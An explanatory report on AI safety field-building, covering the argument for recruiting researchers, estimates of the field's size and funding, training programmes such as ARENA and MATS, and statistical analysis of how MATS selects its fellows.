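# Building a pool of AI safety experts: training, retention and recruitment into government

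## What is AI safety field-building, and how big is the field?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. People could cause such harm by misusing a model, for example to design a pathogen, or a model could cause it by pursuing goals its developers never intended. Technical researchers study and change the AI systems themselves. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, pioneered a branch of this work called AI control, in which researchers look for safeguards that hold even when a model is actively trying to get around them. Governance work concerns the rules and institutions around AI systems. For instance, the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security have explored how chips could be built to enforce limits on the AI that runs on them.

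Both count as direct work, because the researcher or analyst is working on the risk itself. Field-building is work to increase the supply of such people. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the term to cover developing talent and creating infrastructure for AI safety. Some funders call it capacity-building. BlueDot Impact is a typical case. It began in 2021 as a set of reading groups at the University of Cambridge, ran its first AI safety course for 400 people in 2022, and had trained more than 10,000 by 2026. Other field-builders run fellowships, selective and usually paid programmes of about three months in which a newcomer does a project under an established researcher. MATS, in Berkeley and London, is one of the largest. Others organise student groups and conferences, rent out shared offices, make podcasts or give away money.

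The boundary between field-building and other AI safety work is loose. A professor who spends most of her week on research may still train dozens of students, and SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, probably introduced many policymakers to the subject.

Field-builders' recruits go to nonprofits, universities, governments and frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Three government employers matter most for this report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced AI for the British government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does the equivalent job in the US Commerce Department. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

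### The multiplier argument

The main argument for field-building is that recruiting someone can add more research than spending the same time on research. Suppose a researcher can spend the next ten weeks either doing research or persuading an equally able friend to take up AI safety. If the friend agrees and stays, the field gains an entire extra career instead of ten weeks of research, and the researcher almost doubles her lifetime contribution.

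A little algebra makes it easier to see what the argument rests on. Let *h* be the hours she spends recruiting and *T* the hours the recruit will go on to work. Let *p* be the amount by which her effort raises the chance that the friend enters the field, and *q* the value of an hour of the friend's work relative to an hour of her own. Recruiting beats direct work when

*p* × *q* × *T* > *h*, or equivalently *p* × *q* > *h* / *T*.

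A forty-year career is roughly 80,000 hours (hence the name of the careers nonprofit), and ten weeks is 400. The effort is therefore worthwhile if *p* × *q* exceeds 0.5%. If the recruit is as able as she is, a 1 in 200 chance of success is enough to make up for the time she spends.

That very low bar is why the argument appeals to so many people, and why its two premises need careful scrutiny. One is that *p* is meaningfully above zero, meaning that deliberate effort can change what people do with their careers. Career choices might instead depend so heavily on luck, family and temperament that outside encouragement has little effect. This is an empirical question, and Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (Open Philanthropy until 2025), has surveyed several hundred people in the field about it.

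The other premise is that the recruit is about as good as the recruiter, so *q* is close to one. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, meaning that the best people produce far more than their peers. If so, *q* can be far above or below one. An exceptional researcher who gives up her own work to recruit average colleagues may contribute less overall, while an average researcher who recruits one exceptional colleague contributes far more. A bad pitch also does more harm if talent is heavy-tailed, because the most capable people in an audience tend to have high standards and good alternatives, and are perhaps the easiest to put off.

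According to 80,000 Hours, a team of seven at BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If BlueDot's courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to enter the field, it is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, and the result scales directly with it. At 1%, the total would be about ten careers, which is still a respectable result for seven staff but much less impressive.

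*T* is also less certain than it looks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) cites, as a reason for haste, the possibility that AI able to transform society may arrive within the next few years. If only the next three years count, the recruit has about 6,000 useful hours, minus training time, and the break-even point for ten weeks of recruiting rises from 0.5% to nearly 7%. A good recruiter of graduate students might comfortably exceed that, but outreach to schoolchildren probably would not.

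Finally, *q* can be negative. A recruit may do bad work, alienate potential allies, or leave a more useful job to join the field. Some critics think the field as a whole has done harm so far, by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development, or by tying AI safety to liberal politics in ways that make agreement harder. 80,000 Hours, who are field-builders themselves, think bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones. They argue that most field-building only prompts people to think harder about their options, and that people tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them. They also think few people give up on the subject after one bad impression, though they concede that this is hard to check because the people who did are difficult to survey.

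Some people have to do research rather than recruit, and the value of another recruiter depends on how many there already are. The field leaders 80,000 Hours spoke to broadly agreed that there are too few, and that many people now in direct roles should switch to recruiting.

### Counting the people

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017. By 2025 there were more than a thousand.

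The second figure is reasonably close to a count made organisation by organisation. That count adds up guesses of how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on safety at every organisation found to do substantial AI safety work, based on staff pages, LinkedIn entries and publications. In September 2025 the total was around 1,100 FTEs, with about 600 at just under 70 technical organisations and about 500 at nearly 50 organisations that do governance, policy research or advocacy. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to roughly 3,000 over a similar period.

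The estimate of 1,100 leaves some people out and overcounts others. Counting by organisation misses many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who work on safety in departments that don't use the word. The count also listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with 10 FTEs when it had about 18. Broad institutes, however, inflate the governance total. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was listed with 25, though perhaps a quarter of its work bears on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The omissions are probably the larger error, so 1,100 is better read as the staff of known AI safety organisations than as everyone who works on the problem.

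Growth rates are less certain. Curves fitted to the same data show technical FTEs growing 21% a year, technical organisations 24%, and non-technical organisations and staff both around 30%. However, the data for earlier years were reconstructed by assuming that each organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are therefore counted from 2010, when the company was new and almost nobody did such work. This inflates the early staff numbers, so the fitted curves understate staff growth.

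Growth of 21% a year would multiply the field by about 4.6 over eight years, which is inconsistent with growth from a few dozen people to over a thousand. That increase is closer to a factor of 30 and would take more than 50% a year. A similar headcount in 2022 gave about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years works out at 40% a year, although some of that rise comes from organisations that the earlier search missed. A fair guess for recent growth is roughly 30 to 40% a year, with governance work growing faster than technical work since 2022.

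Publications have grown faster than staff. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at machine-learning and AI-ethics venues, found 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Growth accelerated most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. Many authors will have written one safety paper among several on other topics. Still, more than a thousand papers in a year is a lot for 600 full-time researchers, which suggests that a good deal of safety research happens outside listed AI safety organisations.

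As of spring 2026 there was no comparable headcount for the new year. The clearest sign of what has happened since is the money.

### Who pays

Most of the field's philanthropic money comes through Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its capacity-building team, which funds MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many student groups, gave away over $150 million in 2025 and now has eleven staff.

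Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grant-making platform, sets the other funders beside it. Its figures are often best guesses, and it uses a slightly wider definition of Coefficient Giving's AI grants. The largest and best-known funders look like this:

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
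| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Vehicle for Jaan Tallinn's giving, with Moskovitz as second funder from 2026 | $35m | $64m |
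| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m | $20m |

Across all the funders Manifund lists, including smaller ones, Coefficient Giving accounted for roughly 72% of the money in 2025 and should account for about 54% in 2026. These percentages are rough because the totals count some grants twice. They also understate how much of the money depends on Moskovitz's fortune, since he put up $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

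The field relies heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, and this affects which groups can grow. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Good Ventures declines some projects that its own advisers consider outstanding, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. If no other funder of that size exists, such a group stays small or never starts. For policy work, the donor's identity matters as well as the amount. A right-of-centre group benefits from having recognisably right-of-centre backers, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones.

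Many grantees also want less than half of their budget to come from any single source, so each dollar from another donor lets them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Without other donors, they cannot grow even when Good Ventures is willing to give more. Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. That estimate comes from a pitch to donors and deserves some discounting, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

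Having several large funders also reduces the harm to the field when one of them makes a mistake. Coefficient Giving, for example, say they were slow to recognise that more capable AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that they were glad the much smaller Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of it.

Funding decisions also rest with a few dozen people, so what gets built depends to a surprising degree on what they have had time to look at. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, which has made decisions fast. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million towards an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, under the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a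 recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

More donors are likely to appear, though their money may not be independent of the AI industry. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion for all causes, only part of which would go to AI safety. Much of this wealth is equity in the two companies and depends on their planned stock market listings. If AI shares fall, so does the budget for scrutinising AI companies, and TNW points out that this could happen when scrutiny is most needed.

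Some funders have tried to avoid financial conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI safety firms, but by default donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies that the policies it funds would affect.

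## How do people train for AI safety research?

AI safety has no standard degree or licence. Most newcomers put together their own training from short programmes run by separate organisations. Nobody planned these programmes as a single sequence, but they fall into a rough order: an introductory course, a technical bootcamp, a part-time research project, a full-time fellowship and a funded extension. To show what each one adds, this section follows a plausible newcomer, a software engineer who builds mobile apps, codes well in Python and has never trained a neural network.

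### From first course to first project

People can start by joining a university group or taking a BlueDot Impact course, where they spend some evenings reading and arguing about how AI systems might go wrong. They come out knowing the main research agendas and who works on them, but they can't yet run an experiment. The course can also help them get into MATS later. MATS describes its ideal applicant as someone who knows the field about as well as a graduate of BlueDot's technical or governance course, although it encourages people who know less to apply anyway.

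The next step is a bootcamp, where places are far scarcer. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, planned for about 30 participants in its ninth round, from 5 October to 6 November 2026 in London. ARENA covers travel, visas, housing and food but pays no stipend, so the engineer gives up about a month's salary. Participants spend most of each day working through coding exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants.

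The first week is optional and covers the basics of neural networks. In the second, participants build their own version of GPT-2, an early language model, then look inside such models to see how they produce their answers. In one exercise, they reproduce a well-known study of how a model completes a sentence like "Anna and Tom were at the bar, and Tom bought a drink for". The correct answer is Anna, and participants trace which parts of the network produce it. The third week covers reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that companies use to shape a model's behaviour. In the fourth, participants write their own test and run it on current models with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. They spend the last week on a small project, usually repeating a published result and sometimes extending it.

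The ARENA bootcamp teaches little about how to align an AI system, and assumes that participants have learned this in an introductory course. They leave able to run experiments, with some code to show people and a few dozen acquaintances in the field. The bootcamp takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that houses Apollo Research, BlueDot and several fellowships, so participants may well meet their next mentor there.

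The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a 14-week part-time course that suits engineers who can't take a month off. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* presents it as a way to reach the many skilled people shut out by full-time programmes overseas. Another option is ARBOx, a compressed version of ARENA. *Deco's Quick takes* describes a two-month move into the field through ARBOx and ARENA after a career in traditional software, mostly in Apple's programming language Swift.

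The engineer can first try research, which unlike a bootcamp exercise has no known answer, through SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) or AI Safety Camp. Both run remote, unpaid projects that fit around a job or a degree. SPAR applicants choose particular projects and answer questions from the mentor who proposed each one. If the project goes well, she leaves with a piece of research and an established researcher who can vouch for her. According to MATS's *Naci Cankaya*, Cankaya studied AI hardware under one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS, and now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on ways to verify that countries comply with AI agreements.

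### Twelve weeks at MATS

A full-time fellowship is the first stage at which the engineer does research as her job. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the cohort that starts in January 2027 will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and receive $1,600 a week. MATS also covers travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners, and provides $24,000 of computing per fellow. The engineer applies to streams, each led by a mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda.

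Most mentors have full-time research jobs elsewhere and supervise fellows alongside that work. How much freedom they give fellows varies widely. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows in a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks are assigned a direction but choose their own tactics, while a biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude over the topic but warns that he won't debug code. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, often work on several projects and sometimes with several mentors.

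MATS promises fellows at least an hour of a mentor's time each week. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a research manager there, gives 30 minutes as the default meeting length. Advertised streams vary, with some offering 30 to 60 minutes and the Alignment Research Center often giving two or three hours. In the winter of 2023-24, the median fellow estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, including messages between meetings. Two hours is probably the fairest figure to plan around, with the formal meeting as the smaller part of it.

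Boyd Kane, a fellow from January to March 2026, describes one team's routine in *The serious people are in War Mode*. Kane, who had never used a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models, worked with a teammate under Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Their week centred on a Thursday morning meeting of just under an hour, where the pair presented the past week's experiments, discussed the results and agreed on what to try next. Kane sometimes learned there that a full day's work had never had a chance of succeeding. They spent the rest of the week running experiments, with occasional advice from the mentors on Slack.

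This team spent about five of its 12 weeks looking for a good project, while most others spent no more than two. This search may be the part of the programme that best develops research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop weak ones. Kane estimated that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some of the weekend too, but other fellows later disagreed and thought Kane's own hours were unusually long.

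Being in the building also saved the pair from duplicating work. Twice they learned in casual conversation that others were already pursuing an idea they had planned to try. A researcher working alone in a country with few people working on AI safety would have found out only when the papers were published.

The research manager, a MATS employee, handles nearly everything the mentor doesn't. This includes keeping the fellow to her goals, getting stalled projects moving, preparing her for mentor meetings, settling disputes between teammates, and helping her plan her career and, quite often, sleep better. Kane compares the job to that of a life coach who specialises in research.

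MATS developed this role by experiment. Its support staff used to meet fellows when they asked for help, and the staff seldom spoke to mentors. In autumn 2023, a MATS staff member began holding compulsory weekly check-ins with the fellows of Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. They discussed progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, who then received a short written report. He found that the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. When MATS extended the model to the next cohort, the median fellow estimated a gain of ten productive hours over the programme, and the median mentor estimated four. These self-reported gains are modest, but four hours is a useful saving for a mentor who spends about two hours a week on each fellow.

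Halfway through, the engineer submits a research plan. In the 2023-24 version, she had to name the risk that motivated her work, explain how her research could reduce it, and propose a project with specific, measurable goals. Former fellows graded the plans, and many participants reused theirs in grant applications. Writing the plan makes a new researcher explain why a result would matter before she has spent the whole programme trying to get it.

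The programme ends with a symposium for people from across the field. In early 2024, every fellow gave a ten-minute talk over two days. In the cohort described in MATS (2025), which had 98 fellows, ten teams gave talks and everyone presented a poster. The poster is now the standard final milestone.

### The extension and the first job

The 12-week MATS programme is rarely long enough to finish a paper. Fellows in the 2024 extension said that they had only just built up momentum by the end of the main programme, and about three-quarters of them later published their results in some form. The extension now lasts six or 12 months, and MATS arranges the stipend, housing and computing. To get in, fellows need their mentor's endorsement and a good result in a blind review of their two milestones. About three-quarters of fellows continue, and the extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time that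 fellows spend at MATS.

The extension is also the time to look for a job. Kane advises newcomers against applying during the main programme, because interviews take time away from the work that earns a mentor's reference, often the most valuable line on a newcomer's CV. MATS is happy for fellows to leave the extension early for full-time work. Kane suspects that the extension also exists to stop fellows from running out of money and taking the first well-paid capabilities job they find. A year's funding surely makes it easier to wait for a safety role.

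### How MATS has changed

MATS took 63 fellows in the winter of 2023-24 and planned to take 120, with 100 mentors, in the summer of 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. In 2026 it also moved to three cohorts a year and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations and field-building. This changed the purpose of the programme, whose initials once stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and now stand for "Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security".

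MATS has also changed its funding for fellows. It cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30 in the winter of 2023-24, after former fellows said they would have come for less, and the saving paid for about 18 more places. The winter 2027 stipend works out at $40 an hour again. Computing budgets have risen faster. Kane's cohort had $1,000 per fellow per week, and MATS has since doubled that to encourage more ambitious projects. A few of Kane's peers spent more than $40,000 in three months on reinforcement learning experiments, which few newcomers could easily pay for from savings.

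MATS now offers a longer extension and secures the funding for it. MATS's *Program Overview*, written before the 2026 changes, describes a four-month extension for selected fellows. In 2024 those fellows generally also had to win their own grants, so they had to write funding applications in the middle of a ten-week programme. MATS has also centralised the first review of programme applications, which mentors used to handle separately for each stream.

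MATS could grow this much partly because plenty of researchers want to mentor. For the winter of 2024-25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve outside advisers scored the mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored seven or more, and chose some who scored between five and seven to keep a range of research areas.

Choosing mentors in this way influences what the field studies. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, made up 28% of the applicants but 18% of the accepted mentors. One reader of MATS's account objected that outsiders couldn't judge the process without knowing who the advisers were. MATS had kept the names private so that advisers could be frank, but it later published ten of the twelve names. That seems a reasonable compromise, since otherwise a few anonymous experts would be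 deciding which research agendas get dozens of new recruits.

### Other fellowships, and those that AI companies run

An engineer whom MATS turns down can apply to other programs. Pivotal runs for nine weeks in London and, like MATS, offers weekly mentor meetings, a research manager and a possible extension. LASR Labs, also in London, puts fellows into teams of three or four to write one technical paper, which suits people who work better when others depend on them. Astra, at the Constellation office in Berkeley, covers technical research, security and field-building. ERA also runs a paid, in-person fellowship.

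If the engineer would rather work on rules and institutions, she might apply to GovAI, a governance research organisation in London. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a question with a supervisor. They can finish with a journal article, or with an op-ed or white paper if that would reach the right decision-makers.

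Frontier AI companies now run their own fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor. They can work remotely or from Constellation, alongside people from other programmes. By the end, they should produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic runs a paid, in-person programme, Anthropic Fellows, which some people enter after an independent fellowship.

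OpenAI's fellows get credits for its API, the service through which outside customers use its models. They have no access to internal systems and do not see unreleased models or training methods, so an independent fellow with a good computing budget can run many of the same experiments. The advantage of OpenAI's fellowship is nearly five months of contact with its researchers, which should help fellows with both their research and their job prospects.

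The bigger difference is who chooses the research questions. OpenAI set broad and worthwhile priority areas for its fellowship, including safety evaluation, robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. But someone who wants to study how governments could restrain AI companies, or an abstract theory of agents with no near-term product use, is more likely to find a suitable mentor at MATS or GovAI. Programmes with mentors from many organisations also let fellows see several employers before committing to one.

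Companies also influence independent programmes. Anthropic researchers lead one of the streams at MATS, which starts with a session where researchers pitch projects. In summer 2026, MATS expected dozens of pitches from staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. Fellows then spend about a week trying out and ranking projects, and start on their assigned project in the second week. A fellow in this stream may have much the same mentor and project as she would in a company's own programme, but MATS pays her and gives her a research manager.

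| Programme | Place | Length | Money | Intake | What fellows produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | London | 4–5 weeks | No stipend; living and travel costs covered | About 30 | One-week project |
| MATS | Berkeley, London | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 months | $1,600 a week from January 2027 | 120 in summer 2026 | Research plan and poster, often a paper later |
| Pivotal | London | 9 weeks, then up to 6 months | Paid | About 25 | Paper or policy brief |
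| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | Paid | Teams of 3–4 | One technical paper per team |
| GovAI research track | London | 3 months | £12,000 | No figure | Report, article or op-ed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Berkeley or remote | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | No figure | Paper, benchmark or dataset |

### Would a PhD be better?

The traditional way to become a researcher is a PhD, which usually takes three or four years in Britain and five or more in the United States. MATS, including its extension, takes nine to 15 months. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

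Supervision is harder to compare. A PhD student might see a supervisor for about an hour a week, so a MATS fellow who gets two hours with a mentor has more supervision each week. But a PhD lasts much longer. Two hours a week for 12 weeks comes to 24 hours, while an hour a week for 40 weeks a year over four years comes to 160. These figures are illustrative, and some PhD students see their supervisors far less. Even so, a fellowship gives a newcomer concentrated advice over a short period and then expects her to work largely on her own.

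A PhD student can also spend a year on an idea that doesn't work and still graduate, whereas a fellow who does the same has used up the whole programme and most of a long extension. This pushes fellows towards projects that produce results quickly, such as experiments on existing models, and away from deep theoretical work, which generally doesn't fit well into 12 weeks.

Many people do both a PhD and a fellowship. In the 2023-24 winter cohort, 28% of MATS fellows had a PhD or were studying for one. MATS says its ideal applicant has earlier research experience, generally at postgraduate level, so the fellowship relies partly on university training. A software engineer without that background would have to make up for it with strong engineering skills and a good first project.

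MATS has now created a longer option, the MATS Residency. It will take its first residents in early 2027 and support up to 30 people a year for six to 24 months. One track is a two-year research post for people who would otherwise consider a PhD or a postdoc. Another helps established academics and recent PhDs redirect their work towards AI safety. The Residency is for people who already have a serious body of work, so it would follow the engineer's fellowship rather than replace it. The Residency suggests that MATS also thinks some problems need years of sustained effort.

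### How people actually move between programmes

The sequence described so far is tidier than most real careers. One researcher went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that could lead straight into a job, and recorded which other fellowships they had done. Only 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done more than one. Some 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards. The six largest programmes differ quite a lot:

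| Fellowship | Fellows in the data | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People tend to do ERA before other fellowships and MATS after them. ERA fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while MATS fellows were more likely to have done one before. This fits some applicants' impression that MATS and GovAI expect more experience than ERA, Pivotal or Talos. The numbers are small, however, with 17 people moving on from ERA to another fellowship and eight arriving from one.

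Few people moved directly from one programme to a more advanced one. The data contain 13 moves between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. Even if all 29 were moves into MATS by different people, those people would make up only 13% of its fellows. Some people surely leave a short or part-time course off their profile, so the true share is higher. Still, most fellows seem to come from outside this system, perhaps straight from a degree, a PhD or an industry job. An engineer with good research experience need not work through every stage.

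The researcher who compiled the data was surprised that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, and thought it inefficient. This criticism has some merit, since the programmes are meant to be the last step before a job and a repeat fellow takes a place that could have gone to someone new. Repeat fellows also spend time again on introductions and choosing a project.

Three months is a very short time in which to change careers, so a second fellowship is not necessarily a waste. A grantmaker or employer could reasonably regard a fellowship as a block of funding and mentorship, and some people need two. Two nine-week fellowships add up to 18 weeks, while a single MATS fellowship with the shorter extension lasts about 38. It would be strange to count the extra training as waste only when a different organisation provides it.

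Some people may take a second fellowship because they can't find a job. Several fellows finished the 2024 MATS extension unsure what to do next, and one recorded worry was whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option. For them, another fellowship may mostly be a way to pay the rent while they keep applying. The profiles don't show whether someone moved from ERA to MATS for this reason or to learn a harder kind of research. A useful follow-up would ask people whether they had applied for jobs before their second fellowship, and whether it taught them anything the first one hadn't.

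Most repeat fellowships are probably part of a normal length of training, since each programme is short and many of the moves are towards more demanding ones. The possible waste is also limited. Even if none of the 72 people in the data who did a later fellowship needed it, roughly one place would have been wasted for every nine people trained. This figure could rise as recent fellows have more time to apply again.

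## How are fellows chosen, and does the choice predict good work?

Fellowships have far more applicants than places. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Acceptance rates below 5% are now common among AI safety fellowships, so a programme's value depends a good deal on whether it can tell which applicants will do good research.

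The best public evidence on this is MATS (2026), a statistical analysis in 31 parts dated 10 May 2026. It names no author and MATS doesn't seem to have announced it, so it is unclear who published it. But it uses MATS's internal applicant records and gives advice on choosing the next cohort, so the author probably worked at or for MATS. Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

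### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS's central review, first used in full for the summer 2026 cohort, had three stages. Applicants first filled out a form about their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria. On the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined these grades into one score and used it to decide who advanced. Finalists then applied to individual streams, which could interview or test them before ranking the ones they wanted. MATS made offers to the top-ranked finalists and put the others on a waiting list.

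The numbers at each point come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Point reached | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by a stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The analysis's overview puts about 600 people in the last stage, but another part counts 1,059 who applied to streams. MATS let some people through despite low scores, which probably explains some of the difference.

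MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* sets out the formula for the empirical track:

score = 0.50 × *m* × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average: 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics. The multiplier *m* depends on how close the applicant's experience is to the work of the streams she wants to join. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

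Real scores run from 0 to 4, but this example uses marks out of ten because they are easier to follow. Suppose an applicant gets 8 for research skills, 7 for machine learning, 8 for software, 6 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. Her execution mark, which combines machine learning, software and mathematics, is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 7.1. With direct experience, her total is 4 + 2.485 + 0.9 = 7.385. If her research was in a distant field, the research term drops from 4 to 2.4 and her total to 5.785. Full marks in machine learning, software and mathematics would raise that only to 6.8, still below 7.385. This puts accomplished scientists who want to move into AI safety from another subject at a disadvantage.

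MATS set the weights in its composite score by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* fits them to the streams' choices among 480 finalists. The fitted weights are higher for research skills and mathematics, and zero for machine-learning engineering. They predict the choices only slightly better than MATS's own weights, and weighting all five ingredients equally does just as well as MATS's weights. The exact formula doesn't matter much, partly because streams want different people. Interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while AI control streams favoured software engineering and soft skills.

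### Predicting whom mentors will pick

The analysis mostly measures prediction with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 means the score predicts no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

Across all 1,683 applicants who chose the empirical track, the AUC was 0.82. This figure is partly circular, because MATS used the score to decide who reached the streams, and mentors could rank only the applicants they saw. Among finalists the AUC was 0.68, meaning that a finalist ranked by mentors had a higher score than an unranked one about two times in three. That is good enough for sorting a large pile of applications but much too weak for choosing between two strong candidates.

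MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting anyone who scores below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of finalists, on the grounds that streams almost never rank such people. But its table shows that streams ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth of finalists and 30% of the third-lowest tenth, though under 2% of the fourth. By the table's percentages, a cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 ranked finalists in that sample, a quarter of them.

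Many of these successful low scorers had probably reached the last stage as exceptions. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers several such groups, including trainees of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who runs his own selection process. Of 14 Nanda trainees who had missed the cut-off, eight ended up on a stream's list, mostly through his process. Someone who has worked with a candidate may well know things the score doesn't reflect. A strict cut-off might therefore be fine for ordinary applicants, but only if MATS can still make exceptions.

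MATS also advanced 14 people for outstanding results on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical finalists, though with so few people the difference could easily be luck. The author calls the result a clear success because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring ordinary finalists. But those finalists averaged 0.06 out of 4, compared with 2.55 for the coders, so almost any group would have beaten them.

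### Predicting who will do well

Being picked by a mentor is only a stand-in for doing good research. MATS also asks mentors to rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings when the analysis appeared, so the evidence comes from earlier cohorts.

In the three previous cohorts, scores on a coding test from CodeSignal, a commercial testing company, predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, as expected since reviewers used the test. But among the people admitted, those with higher scores did not get higher ratings from their mentors later. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports rank correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between the scores and the ratings, where 1 would mean that the test and the mentors ranked fellows in the same order and 0 that the two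 rankings were unrelated.

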